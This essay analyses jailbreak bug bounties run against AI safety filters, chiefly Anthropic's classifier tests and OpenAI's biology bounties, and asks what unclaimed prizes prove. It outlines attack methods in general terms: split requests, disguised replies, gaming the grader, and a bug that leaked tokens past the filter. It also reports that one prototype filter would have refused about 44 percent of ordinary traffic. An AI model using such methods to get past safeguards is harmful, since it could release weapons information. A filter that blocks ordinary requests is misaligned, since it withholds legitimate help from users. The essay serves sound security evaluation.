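Anthropic explained the system's design to the contestants and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. An answer counted if an AI grader found at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the test, contestants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

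No report contained answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 85 reports that the researchers analysed had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five answers, and no contestant had more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000. Almost $3,000 of that was for surveys about working hours, and the rest was presumably for partial successes.

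Anthropic announced that contestants spent more than 3,000 hours on the effort. The researchers' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with contestants' self-reported hours, which the researchers say may be too high.

One report did seem to answer everything. The researchers traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the filter had flagged that reply, and they didn't count the report because the filter had worked. A real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The published result of zero therefore describes the filters, and the whole system, which is what contestants attacked, did worse.

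The prototype's filters also blocked harmless material and would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A developer that reports an unclaimed prize should therefore also publish how often its system refuses normal requests.

### Four winners in a week

For the improved version, Anthropic trained the filters from a smaller model and gave them a longer list of permitted content. These filters covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The public test apparently used this version or a similar one.

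| | First test | Public test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Entry | By application | Open to anyone |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People counted | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Entrants who answered every question | None | Four |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

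The public test began without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh.

Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the contestant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. The remaining two got answers to all eight questions but didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The announced prizes came to $30,000, and Anthropic also chose to pay $25,000 to the two winners who had qualified for neither prize.

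The result depended heavily on the closing date. The Decoder (2025) quotes a February 9 post in which Jan Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The test closed the next day. If it had closed a day earlier, Anthropic might have reported a second unclaimed prize.

The count of one universal jailbreak is also a minimum. Only the first could earn the $20,000, so once someone had won it, contestants who found another were promised no reward for reporting it.

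The published results cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level, a group Anthropic chose to represent people with jailbreaking experience. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours trying the system. Four successes are 1.2 percent of the 339 and 0.03 percent of everyone who tried.

### What none out of 183 rules out

Suppose each person in the first test had the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that all 183 failed is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.6 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6 percent among similar people. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of people, so to rule out a success rate of one in 1,000, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 contestants, all of them failing.

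The public test's 1.2 percent is within that limit. If 1.2 percent of the people in the first test had been able to pass every question, there would still have been an 11 percent chance that none of the 183 did. The public rate for universal jailbreaks alone was one in 339, which would give a 58 percent chance that none of the 183 found one. The first prize could easily have gone unclaimed even if the two systems were equally hard to jailbreak.

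Counting hours instead of people gives a different result. Four complete passes in 3,700 hours is one every 925 hours. At that rate, the chance of no passes in 4,720 hours would be only 0.6 percent, which suggests that the first test really was harder. But if the rate is based on the 10,000 hours that everyone spent on the public test, the chance rises to about 15 percent. It isn't clear which total is right, since most of the extra hours came from people who never passed a level.

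These calculations also treat contestants as independent. Jailbreakers read the same guides and share methods, so 183 people may amount to far fewer independent attempts. If they amounted to only 50, the upper limit would rise from 1.6 percent to about 6 percent.

The calculation also doesn't allow for learning. A person who has failed for five days has often learned something that makes success on the sixth more likely. If all 339 people in the public test had joined by the end of the fifth day, the same formula would have put the success rate below 0.9 percent, but two days later the rate was 1.2 percent.

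Even a reliable upper limit on the share of people who can find a universal jailbreak would be only partly reassuring, because once one of them publishes it, everyone else can use it.

### Does one method have to answer everything?

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

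The first test's data partly support him. Four reports contained at least a half-detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Contestants therefore answered each of the ten questions to that standard at least once, and a group that pooled its methods could have answered all ten. The paper reports these numbers, but a reader who saw only the headline result would miss them.

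Anthropic chose this criterion because it mainly fears a non-expert using the model to build a weapon. Such a person can't check the model's answers, so they have to be reliable. The person also needs help with most of a long series of steps, and general knowledge isn't enough at any of them. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs, while an attack that gets one answer provides little help.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model in which making a weapon takes several steps. Because their best contestant got six answers out of ten, they assume an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information is useless and the steps are independent, a 10-step process succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰) and a 20-step process about 0.004 percent of the time.

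The criterion's weak point is that it doesn't account for what attackers already know or can find elsewhere. An attacker who has six answers out of ten needs only the other four, and can look for them in a textbook, in another AI model or with a different jailbreak. Someone with training in chemistry may be stuck on just one step. The criterion suits the threat Anthropic describes, but it would be a poor measure of how well the filters work against a trained person or a group.

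Still, partial successes can look more serious than they are. Many of the highest-scoring reports in the first test exploited the grader. Contestants asked about a harmless process with similar vocabulary, or got a reply so long that it covered the grader's checklist. The researchers believe many of these answers were much less useful than the unprotected model's.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less accurate, and a novice wouldn't know which answers were wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and to 49 percent with the other.

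Organisers don't have to choose between the two views. Anthropic's first test paid by the number of questions participants got the model to answer. This gave people a reason to report partial jailbreaks, so the researchers could publish the whole range of results.

### Anthropic's later bounties

Anthropic then tested four more systems in the same way, with eight questions about the same kinds of weapon and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as serious if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions that are at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. By a similar standard, the nine best reports in the first test would also have counted as serious.

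| System | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version intended for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

All four systems refused less than 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic, so customers could use them. Contestants found no jailbreak that answered everything in the last two systems, but this is stronger evidence of security for the third than for the fourth. If the fourth system had been exactly as weak as the first, contestants would have found an average of about 1.1 such jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 32 percent chance of finding none. For the third system, which received nearly three times as many queries, that chance would have been only 4 percent.

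The third system's zero is the better evidence by this calculation. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty may well have shown that the system was harder for its own contestants to jailbreak, but it did not show that these experts could succeed.

Anthropic also changed the rewards for the last two systems. It paid more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions, and added 5 percent for each answer with at least 75 percent of the unprotected model's detail. This should encourage contestants to focus on the attacks Anthropic fears most, but it also makes the counts harder to compare, because a contestant with a partial jailbreak had less reason to finish it or write it up.

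### Other reasons nobody wins

A prize can go unclaimed because it is too small. Anthropic's first test paid about $20 per estimated hour, excluding the surveys, which is low pay for a security specialist. The researchers say that contestants might have found more powerful attacks with a sufficient incentive. If the reward rose until somebody claimed it, the final amount would give at least some idea of what a break costs.

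Contestants may also have too little time. The only jailbreak that got every question answered under the combined filter took 100 hours to find, according to the contestant who found it. People in the first test averaged about 26 hours each, so few of them can have spent that long. Someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would give up $10,000 by spending 100 hours on the search. If success paid $25,000 and failure paid nothing, she would need a better than 40 percent chance of winning to expect a profit.

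A prize may also go unclaimed because the judge made a mistake. In the public test, the AI grader refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26 percent of submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Most people resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded submissions from the two contestants who had stopped one level short. In a contest with only a handful of potential winners, one wrong rejection could leave the prize unclaimed.

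The task can also be very narrow. OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions from ChatGPT agent with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts, which partly addresses Willison's objection. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the single-prompt task on GPT-5 as well.

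By April 2026, the challenge had shrunk to five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and required that attacks not set off moderation. It no longer offered a fixed prize for attacks that used several prompts, only smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion, so a person who could get all five answers with two prompts wouldn't know whether OpenAI would pay for the work.

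OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement, which in 2025 covered every prompt, reply, finding and communication, may also put people off. Anthropic named the winners of its public test, which is useful to people building a career. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's public safety bounty, so people who don't get into its private programme can't submit them there instead.

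### A result that outsiders can't read

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anybody had won the earlier $25,000 prize.

Outsiders can explain the increase in several ways. Perhaps nobody had won and OpenAI wanted people to try harder, or somebody had won and OpenAI fixed the flaw and expected the next one to take more work. Or it may have wanted to attract better applicants. Contestants who know the answer can't reveal it without breaking their agreements. An unclaimed prize may still be useful evidence to OpenAI, which knows who tried and for how long, but it isn't evidence for anyone else.

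To make a result usable, a developer would have to publish how many people made a serious attempt, how it defined "serious", how experienced those people were, and how many hours and queries they used. It could publish all of this without revealing an attack. Experience matters because 20 specialists test a system differently than 2,000 beginners do.

An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence of security when contestants had an easier job than real attackers would. Anthropic's contestants got quick feedback from the grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged for the whole week of the public test. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it found a hole. The evidence is weaker if contestants had no automated tools or only a few days.

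Partial successes are probably the most informative results to publish. If the best of 183 people gets one answer out of ten, a complete success seems unlikely any time soon. In Anthropic's first test, nine reports got seven or more answers by the easier standard, so it would have been reasonable to guess that someone would eventually get all ten.

Anthropic published most of this for its first test, including the refusal rate and the bug, which is why outsiders can criticize the result in such detail.

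### Replaying the attacks on later models

A contest also produces attacks that researchers can try on other systems, whether or not anyone won. Replaying these attacks can help show how much each safeguard contributes, which is hard to learn from the contest itself because contestants attack the whole system at once. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from their first test, switching on different safeguards.

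| Safeguards | Attack success rate, per prompt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and the filter on prompts | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The filters clearly provided most of the protection. But the first row shows a strange result: five out of six prompts failed to get a harmful answer even from a model with no safeguards. The researchers think this is because contestants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. The prompts were shaped by the system they were written to attack, so they would be a poor test for a model with a different kind of defence.

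The improved filters did even better on the same prompts, though Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody had been attacking that version, so the result may not be representative. In their tests of the chemical-weapons version with synthetic attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and no single way of transforming a question worked on all ten questions in the set. But people in the public test then found a universal jailbreak within a week, so a low average success rate does not rule out a single attack that works on everything.

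Cunningham and colleagues used a collection more carefully when choosing between filter designs. They took about 7,000 exchanges from contestants whose attacks had not been used in training, so a filter couldn't score well just by recognising someone's style. They also set every filter to refuse the same share of harmless chats. When they combined two filters, they chose the best mix using the test attacks themselves, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, although an equal mix did almost as well. They warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to fit their defences to a limited set of cases.

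Testing an old model and a new one with attacks that broke the old one can make the new one look more secure when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally weak, and an attack written for one works on the other half the time. The old model will fail nearly every time and the new one only half the time, because nobody has written attacks for the new one yet. Attacks collected on a third model would make the comparison fairer.

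The benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 agent challenge has this problem when researchers use it to test models that weren't in the contest. It may also favour the contest's sponsors, which, unlike other companies, received all the attacks and could train their next models on them.

A stored collection of attacks gives its most trustworthy result when an old attack still works, because the model is then certainly vulnerable. A developer can run the collection before every release to catch flaws that have come back. If every attack fails, the developer could learn more by giving the attacks to a few experienced contestants and recording how long they take to get one working again.
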